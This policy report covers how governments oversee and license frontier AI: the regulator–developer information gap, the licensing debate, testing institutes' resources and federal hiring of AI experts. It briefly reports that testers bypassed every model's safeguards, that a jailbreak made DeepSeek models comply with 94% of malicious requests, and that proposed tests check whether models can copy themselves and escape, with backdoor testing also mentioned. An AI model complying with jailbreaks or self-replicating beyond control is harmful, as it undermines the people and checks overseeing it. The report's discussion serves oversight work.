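# Public institutions for overseeing and licensing frontier AI

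## What does overseeing frontier AI require of a government?

Overseeing frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do, judging whether the dangers are acceptable, and acting when they are not. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Governments already supervise many products that contain AI, such as medical devices, but frontier models fit badly into that arrangement because they have no single use. The same model can draft a contract, write software and look for security holes in a bank's network, while the authorities for medicines or banking each oversee only the uses in their own field.

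"Near the highest level" is too loose for a statute, so legislators have looked for something they can measure. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer is one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A computing threshold is attractive largely because a company can usually work out before training whether it will cross it. But computing power tracks ability only loosely. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that better algorithms can give small models abilities that only large ones used to have, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. To address this, a California department will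 review the definitions every year from 2027, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Why the developer knows more than the official

A developer knows more about its model than a government does, partly because it built the model. It chose the training data, saw what went wrong during development, ran the internal tests and keeps logs of how customers use the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers do not disclose much of this information, in some cases because it is proprietary. This can make safety precautions hard to verify. For example, filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an official who cannot see the data will struggle to tell whether the developer filtered it.

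Regulators need more than access to a developer's files. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) deals with lawsuits, but its analysis also applies to regulators. Outsiders lack expertise, computing power and the developer's own software tools, as well as documents and logs. Expertise comes first in practice, because without it an outsider cannot make a precise request or rebut a technical answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes the knowledge a regulator needs to talk credibly with developers from the knowledge needed to build a system. AI governance relies largely on the first kind, which the paper argues becomes less adequate as models become more capable.

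The gap is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Officials cannot independently establish which internal systems exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator often needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities or use to show that the law covers it, but cannot compel the developer to disclose those facts until it has shown that the law applies. California's statute partly addresses internal deployment by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developers make the assessments and write the summaries themselves, and their duty to publish a transparency report begins only when they make a model available to a third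 party. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers also disclose information about the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of internal models.

The consequences became visible in Washington in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The think tank IFP reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending American critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks after its release. It also described briefings to policymakers as infrequent and "sanitized". Congress increasingly learns about AI from the companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 102 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, of whom 15% were academics and 37% came from industry, up from 13% in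 2017.

Developers cannot fully explain how their own models work, and governments know things that companies do not. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, concedes that no private company can replicate the federal government's combination of classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A developer can establish that its model answers questions about pathogens, but judging whether the answers would help somebody build a weapon may require facts that only a government laboratory has.

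### From watching to punishing

A government's tasks differ in how far they intrude on the company. The least intrusive is tracking which models exist, what they can do and who is ahead. Officials can do much of this from public sources. Testing requires more work from both the government and the company, particularly pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release. This work is slow. A model's best performance depends on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that produces it. IFP notes that they must then read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it found a solution by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Enough of this work leads to standards. These are shared documents that set out how to measure a danger or what a sound safeguard looks like, and they aren't binding until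 a law or a contract refers to them.

Up to this point a government can rely on the companies' goodwill, but it generally needs a statute to demand information. California's statute requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If officials also have the power to inspect, they don't have to depend on a company's written account, because they can read its records, question its staff and run tests of their own choosing. With the power to order changes, they can require a stronger safeguard, restrict who may use a model or have it withdrawn.

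Under a licensing system, a company may not start until the state agrees, whereas under all the other arrangements it may go ahead unless the state objects. Punishment, by fine, prosecution or loss of the licence, is the harshest step, and the other steps depend on it, since a company can ignore a demand if there is no penalty for doing so. Guha and colleagues point to American clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules. The penalties can run to thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose them.

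Lawyers use the term oversight powers for the powers to demand information, inspect, test, order changes, stop an activity and impose penalties. Public bodies differ in how many of these they hold. An advisory testing body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines models and reports what it finds. A regulator, such as the EU AI Office within the European Commission, can compel companies to act. A licensing authority, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for civilian reactors, decides who may begin an activity. If all three kinds of body ran the same test on a model and got the same bad result, the testing body would warn the company and the government, the regulator could order a repair, and the licensing authority would withhold permission.

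Legislators can also choose how much say the state has before an activity starts. Driving offers an everyday example of each option.

| Form | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell an authority, then carry on | A motorist who moves house sends the vehicle office the new address |
| Registration | Join an official list, with no prior judgement of safety | A car gets a number plate |
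| Licence | Obtain permission, which can carry conditions and which the authority can withdraw | A driver passes a test, may have to wear glasses, and can lose the licence |
| Ban | Do not do it | No permit allows anyone to drive drunk |

Official names do not reliably show which oversight schemes are licences. Guha and colleagues describe registration as closer to ticking a box, and licensing as a system in which officials review and deliberate before giving approval. By that measure, the American "registration" of pesticides is a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. A review that is voluntary in law can also be a de facto licence if, in practice, companies do not release a model without passing it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the American pre-release review of June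 2026 "voluntary in form". Whether it is voluntary in substance depends on how companies and officials behave.

### Why staff, powers and licences depend on one another

A licensing authority for frontier AI needs specialists. Without them, officials would approve applicants they trust and keep asking the others for more documents, without learning whether any of the models are safe. The authority also needs expertise for more than the first decision. Guha and colleagues note that somebody has to write the criteria, watch for breaches and decide when to revoke a license. Developers also update their models frequently, so somebody must judge when an update is large enough to require a new application.

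A legal deadline does not solve this. OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models, set a fixed period for it, and let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware. That would protect companies from an agency that stalls, but a legislature could also weaken the safeguard by underfunding CAISI, without voting to repeal it. OpenAI sensibly asks that CAISI get money and staff before new duties, but a statute cannot easily guarantee next year's budget.

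If a government's experts have no legal powers, the company decides which version of a model they see, for how long, and how much of its internal records they can read. The experts can assess that model well and still miss a more capable one that nobody mentioned. Powers without experts are little better, since officials who can demand anything must still know what to ask for. Even a simple register faces both problems. Guha and colleagues observe that some of what developers declare can be checked only through an in-depth audit, which the agency may lack the authority or capacity to conduct.

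Perhaps the best practical argument for licensing is that it can ease the information problem by moving the burden of proof from the official to the company. The applicant usually submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To review it critically, the authority still needs people who could have written one. It also needs powers to find developers that never apply.

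### How licensing entered the debate

Licensing became a prominent political proposal on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman asks for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check compliance. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems and that existing models did not need it.

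The other witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted products to pass a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before they reached a hundred million people, and an agency that could recall them afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses through existing agencies, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would help, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". This drift towards serving the industry instead of the public is called regulatory capture. Hawley proposed letting injured people sue instead, but Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run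 circles around" them if the agencies lacked scientific expertise.

Industry figures objected within two days. In AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), Alex Ratner, head of the AI company Snorkel AI, called the proposal "self-serving" and a way to reserve AI for a chosen few. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games found a licence to write code as abhorrent as a licence to write words. Florian Douetteau of the software company Dataiku approved of the proposal but said the licensing process would have to keep pace with innovation. That July, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

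*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the most developed early case against licensing. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, so the state would have to monitor data centres, and ever more of them as training grew cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They put the cost of Falcon, then among the best open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), at under $1 million. They concluded that licensing would hold back any given capability for "at most" a few years, while helping incumbents. This is a strong argument against trying to restrict a particular capability permanently. It is weaker against licensing meant to examine each new level of capability when the first few companies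 reach it, and Kapoor and Narayanan granted that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible. Such a rule could still help incumbents, because a high threshold exempts small firms only until they are ready to compete at the top.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary pre-release review. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for a licensing agency three years earlier, but the company's blueprint, dated the same day as the order, called instead for compulsory evaluation by a body with no power to block a release.

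## Which public bodies examine frontier AI today, and what resources do they have?

CAISI, which would run the compulsory evaluations proposed in OpenAI's blueprint, receives $10 million a year from Congress. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office can compel developers to act. It relies partly on contractors for technical work.

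### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The British government set up UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. The testers also bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was becoming harder. Finding a general way past the protections against biological misuse took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Measuring such trends requires testing successive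 models over several years.

The Biden administration founded CAISI, also in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) describes how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick asked it to be the industry's main contact in government, evaluate American and foreign models, sign voluntary agreements with companies and help write guidelines. The Commerce Department also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. No statute establishes the centre, so a secretary can change it at will.

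Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that a September order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. CAISI has been renamed again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name remains more familiar.

CAISI's published work has mostly concerned Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. The DeepSeek models are open-weight, so CAISI could download them without the company's permission. The evaluations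 are good evidence of CAISI's technical skill but provide little evidence of its access to American companies' unreleased models.

Its leadership has been unstable. ABC News reported that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. For a small team, losing three senior people from its own offices could matter as much as a budget cut, although some observers told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring more money.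 ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST is seeking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in January 2024, and the EU AI Act later gave it the job of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but not all of them were available to examine frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research, robotics and the use of AI in public services. It buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Its best-known product is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, in which independent experts set out how developers can meet their duties under the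 Act. The office has a longer record in drafting codes than in testing models, which requires different skills.

| Body | Set up | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Part of a ministry, no statute | About £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff (2025) | Voluntary agreements |
| CAISI | 2023, restructured June 2025 | Commerce Department decision, no statute | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Voluntary agreements, open-weight models |
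| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision and EU AI Act | Over 125 staff across all its work (2025) | Legal right to demand access since August 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Part of a government technology agency | About 30 staff (2025) | Voluntary cooperation |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | University centre that the government designated | S$50 million founding grant (2022) | Voluntary cooperation, open-weight models |
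| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | Voluntary cooperation |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Government programme | Mostly the staff of partner institutions | Voluntary cooperation |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Association of existing institutes | Its members' own staff | Members' own models and public ones |

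### The Asian institutes

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency and has concentrated on guidance. In September 2024 it published a guide to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The Singaporean team worked with partners from other countries to test two open-weight models in ten languages, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The small institute's contribution is useful because American and British testers work mainly in English.

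South Korea's institute is part of a state electronics research centre and joined a 2025 exercise in which several governments tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). India's hub funds work at universities and other partners, including projects on detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. This spreads skills around the country but leaves no large central team that could examine a new frontier model at short notice.

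The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that represents the country abroad and includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory published results from tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. Authority over developers lies with the Cyberspace Administration of China, through the country's registration system, and not with the association.

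### Access by voluntary agreement

Outside the EU, these bodies mostly rely on developers' voluntary cooperation to see unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release.

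Such agreements give the developer help from government specialists and give the government an early look at upcoming models. An agency can also sign one in weeks, whereas a statute can take years. But the developer can refuse a request or decline to renew the agreement. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model have a reason to be lenient when assessing the current one, even if nobody asks them to be.

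### What an equipped CAISI would cost

In May 2026 IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and costed two versions of the centre. It put CAISI's existing funding at about $15 million a year. Of this, $10 million was the fiscal year 2026 appropriation, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026.

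A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and meet with industry twice a year. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or to add AI incidents to industry standards. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, could do everything in the plan.

The larger estimate starts from a salary of $195,200, the top rate on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio it took from NIST's accounts, to cover the other costs of employing someone. This brings the cost of each employee to about $351,000. Dividing the cost of each workstream by that amount gives its number of staff.

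| Part of the estimate | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Four workstreams together** | **$52.0 million** | **148** |
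| Leadership, operations, briefing and support | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Further overhead, 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1 million | |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7 million | |
| **Total** | **$84.0 million** | **184** |

IFP publishes the four workstream costs, the percentages and the total. The other amounts are calculated backwards from $84 million. They imply about one person in leadership or support for every four in the workstreams, a higher ratio than the one support person for every six to ten technical staff that IFP quotes. Leaders and briefers may account for some of the difference.

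Because overhead, contracts and computing are all percentages of staff costs, the total depends almost entirely on how many people the centre employs and what each costs. One more employee adds about $456,000. If the multiplier were 1.5 instead of 1.8, the total would fall to about $70 million. IFP set the staffing levels after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at comparable bodies such as UK AISI, so the levels rest on informed judgement about how much a government ought to know. IFP calls them conservative in at least one area, testing models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has planted). Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this, so many more researchers could usefully work on it.

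The salary assumption is weaker, because IFP applies the same rate to everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the normal federal cap. The computing share also looks low. Testing an agent can mean letting it work for hours and repeating the attempt many times, which uses far more computing power than asking it a set of short questions. Raising that share from 8% to 25% would bring the total to about $96 million.

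At $456,000 a person, the sums under discussion in Washington would pay for very different organisations.

| Proposal or budget | Amount per year | Staff at IFP's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| The same, with the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| Obernolte's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
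| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | 184 |
| Obernolte's own estimate | About $100 million | 219 |

The president's $27 million request would pay for slightly more than the limited centre. It includes an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the releases of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the shortage of testers more pressing.

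Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At a hearing in July, described in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte said the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had earlier proposed writing that figure into the bill but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the exact need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported it. Obernolte's figure is round and does not independently confirm IFP's estimate.

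Even if the bill passes, it would only authorise spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. By early December 2026, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for 2027. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate's draft bills, including one that covers NIST, appeared only on 12 November, a month before temporary funding was due to expire. The House version would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, according to House Appropriations Democrats, who describe the bill as a cut to the agency. The period covered by the technology loan ended in September. Unless new money arrives, CAISI has about $5 million a year less than it had when IFP described its budget as that of "a small pilot project".

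The administration could find some money for CAISI without Congress. IFP suggests using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses or moving funds within NIST, whose leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of an account of about $1.1 billion. Moving money within NIST would become harder if Congress cut the agency's research budget. Other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff, but IFP considers these two measures insufficient even for the limited centre.

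### What salaries do not cover

Testers need computing power, though much less than developers do. FAS estimates that building an industrial-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas evaluating existing models takes millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. The US Department of Energy already runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, according to the House Science Committee. But these machines serve many other scientific and military projects, and they do not help if a developer will not let its model leave the company's servers.

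Where the model runs also matters for secrecy. When testers query a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to see their questions. That is acceptable for an ordinary programming test, but not for a question that reveals which step in making a weapon the government considers hardest. To ask such questions, officials need secure rooms, computers cut off from public networks, staff with security clearances and a copy of the model that the developer trusts them to protect. Lutnick's instructions limit CAISI to unclassified evaluations, so it has to work with bodies such as the Department of Energy on the most sensitive ones. IFP expects such partners to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which lowers its cost estimate for CAISI but leaves part of the cost in other agencies' budgets.

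Early access gives testers time, which extra funding cannot replace. The American and British institutes cautioned in their 2024 evaluations that their testing time was limited and that longer testing could have revealed more. An agency with 184 employees that receives a model three days before release may learn less than one with 40 employees that receives it two months before. Testers also learn more if the developer provides a version without its usual safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

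Links to intelligence agencies matter because a test can show that a foreign model writes good attack software, but not whether a hostile government is using it. The AI Action Plan recommends that CAISI and the intelligence agencies gather information on advanced foreign AI projects. IFP's equipped centre would help decide what those agencies look for and help set up a network through which banks, utilities and other companies could warn one another of AI-enabled attacks.

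### A national laboratory and a NIST foundation

FAS proposes a National AI Laboratory to get round some of these limits. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for a government department under a long-term contract. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. The laboratory's staff would not be civil servants, so it could pay them more, and FAS argues that the freedom to publish would attract researchers who feel constrained in industry.

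FAS describes two sizes of laboratory. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as IFP's limited CAISI. FAS compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The full laboratory would evaluate new models regularly, advise on export controls and study how to predict a model's behaviour from tests.

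The main drawback is delay, since recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The Commerce Department's existing cybersecurity centre, which the non-profit MITRE runs, took 17 months from its first public notice in April 2013 to the award of the contract. Several generations of models could appear in that time. The department must also show that no existing institution meets the need and that it has enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work. A laboratory would therefore add to the case for a competent CAISI, since someone in government has to set the laboratory's tasks and read its results critically. FAS acknowledges that older laboratories have had problems, including drift beyond their original purpose and, at the Department of Energy, complaints of micromanagement.

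The other proposal is a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists to support NIST's work. Members of Congress introduced the EPIC Act, which would create the foundation, in the previous Congress and again in the current one. IFP thinks the foundation could pay for fellowships and large partnerships that are awkward to run under federal rules, but says CAISI's core work would still need public money. FAS agrees that a foundation could not supply lasting technical capacity on a large scale. The foundation might help most with short fellowships, which could bring specialists into CAISI while Congress debates the budget. If frontier developers donated, though, they would be helping to fund the people who test their models.

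## How can a government hire experts whom AI companies also want?

IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI assumes that 184 suitable people would take the jobs. Many of them could earn far more elsewhere. Officials usually cannot offer them more, because the law fixes most federal salaries.

### The size of the pay gap

The General Schedule, which sets the pay of most American civil servants, has 15 grades with ten steps in each, plus a supplement that varies by city. In 2026 nobody on it can earn more than $197,200. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the last three steps of the highest grade all carry the same salary because of this cap. The Commerce Department merges the grades into five wide bands, which gives managers more freedom over a recruit's starting pay, but the top band in its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) also stops at $197,200.

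A few posts pay more. *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, allows up to $228,000 for senior-level and scientific staff. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, explains that an agency can add a bonus of 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. Total pay normally cannot exceed the top rate for cabinet members, now $253,100, so someone already at the General Schedule cap can gain at most about $56,000.

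The pay gap widens with experience. According to FAS, senior researchers at AI companies earn at least five times the ordinary federal pay cap, while many new PhDs earn twice the cap. Fortune (2025) reported that some new PhDs received offers in the high six or even seven figures. Much of this pay is stock. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker across about 4,000 employees, according to Fore (2026), but individual awards vary widely, and employees of a private company cannot always sell their shares. The research group Epoch AI estimates that researchers' annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a few stars. No government will compete for those stars, so it is more useful to compare government pay with the middle of the market.

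| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US General Schedule, maximum (2026) | $197,200 |
| US senior-level and scientific posts (2026) | $151,661 to $228,000 |
| UK AISI, most offers (September 2026) | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| New PhD at an AI company, FAS estimate | About $390,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company, FAS estimate | About $980,000 or more |
| OpenAI, average stock award | $1.5 million, on top of salary |

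The British figures come from *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute. At $1.30 to the pound, the institute's top salary is about $190,000, slightly below the American cap, so it has not recruited its staff by paying more than the US government does.

The EU AI Office uses the EU's common staff grades, which have no separate scale for AI researchers. It has hired technology specialists as contract agents, whose contracts in the Commission's departments generally last at most six years. EU salaries are exempt from national income tax, so they are worth more than they first appear. However, the office can do little to raise an offer for an exceptional candidate.

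### Obstacles other than pay

Federal hiring is slow even when a candidate accepts the salary. For ordinary posts, agencies must follow set procedures for advertising the job and for scoring and ranking applicants. Congress and earlier administrations designed these rules to prevent favouritism, and they still serve that purpose, but a specialist with another offer may not wait for the result.

Citizenship rules further reduce the pool of candidates. American agencies normally fill ordinary civil service posts with US citizens, and work with classified material requires a security clearance, which non-citizens generally cannot get. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. In its advertisement, UK AISI invites people of any nationality to apply. It requires a basic security check and a criminal record check, prefers people who could pass a stricter counter-terrorism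 check, and requires higher clearance only for particular roles.

Stock creates a legal problem as well as a pay gap. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, so recruits usually have to sell the relevant shares or stay out of the matter. A separate law bars anyone other than the government from paying officials for their government work. This was a problem for recruits with restricted stock units, which are shares a company promises an employee and delivers in instalments, usually only while the employee stays. In a blog post, OPM called the issue "an existential challenge" to recruiting from companies, because nearly every candidate would have such awards and giving them up would be unworkable.

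The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, removed part of the obstacle to hiring these experts. The office concluded that an employee who takes unpaid leave from a large listed company to work for the government for a year could continue to vest in stock awarded earlier, because the payments rewarded past work for the company. It considered, among other things, whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf and whether the company would make the same payments to staff who were not in government.

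That reasoning does not apply well to an AI overseer. The office assumed that recruits would take no part in anything affecting their own company, and that they would work on discrete technology projects, not policy. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could hardly test OpenAI's models under those conditions. Testing a rival's model could also be a problem, since a bad result might benefit OpenAI. The office did not consider start-up stock, which may be subject to different rules. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, as saying that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. It would be safer for an overseer's recruits to leave their company and sell its shares, perhaps with help from the government when the shares have no ready market.

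Researchers also need computing power and access to models. UK AISI advertises "ample compute" and access to several frontier models before release. The America First Policy Institute reports that American agencies are short of secure computing for sensitive AI work, which would frustrate even well-paid specialists.

Federal jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay. In 2025 the Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That March it also closed 18F, a team that built digital services for federal agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Recruits from industry have a further reason to hesitate after what happened to Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's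 technical staff who directed CAISI for only days in April 2026. MeriTalk relayed a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government that rules out people who have worked at them loses many of those who understand the models best.

### Faster routes into the civil service

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip most of the ordinary ranking process when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. OPM has approved it for technical AI roles until 2028, and agencies often use it. The authority shortens the search but does not raise salaries, and the America First Policy Institute considers attracting suitable candidates the harder problem.

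Agencies can also place people in the "excepted service", a set of posts outside the normal competition. A manager can then approach a particular researcher instead of waiting for them to apply. IFP expects CAISI to need such posts, or senior scientific ones, for its team leaders, because they would have to earn more than the General Schedule allows. But the formal competition protects against patronage, so an agency that avoids it needs another check on quality, such as technical interviews by people who already do the work.

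The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave NIST its own authority to appoint a limited number of critical technical experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules. This fits CAISI's needs well, since a few experienced researchers can direct the work of many others. But the posts still need funding, and candidates may see an appointment as risky if it depends on the support of NIST's leaders, who keep changing.

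OPM can approve "critical position pay", which allows a salary above the normal limit for a specific job. The Pentagon has a broader power to hire "highly qualified experts" and pay them outside the usual range. The America First Policy Institute suggests a similar power for hiring AI experts, with up to 20 in each agency. Twenty people would be a small addition to a large department, but that is nearly as many as CAISI's $10 million appropriation would support at IFP's rates.

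### Loans, fixed terms and fellowships

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre can lend an employee to an agency and share the cost with it. The employee keeps a job to return to. CAISI also accepts guest researchers and works with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

The difficulty is that an outside body chooses, employs and sometimes helps to pay someone who shapes public policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* raised this concern about the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, replied that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. An agency can reduce the concern by publishing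 who pays each borrowed employee and leaving final decisions to its permanent staff.

The US Tech Force is the largest recent attempt to recruit technologists for fixed terms. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 to place 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for about two years. OPM tests and screens applicants centrally, then passes their names to agencies, which do the hiring and pay salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. About 40 companies help train the recruits, and some lend managers.

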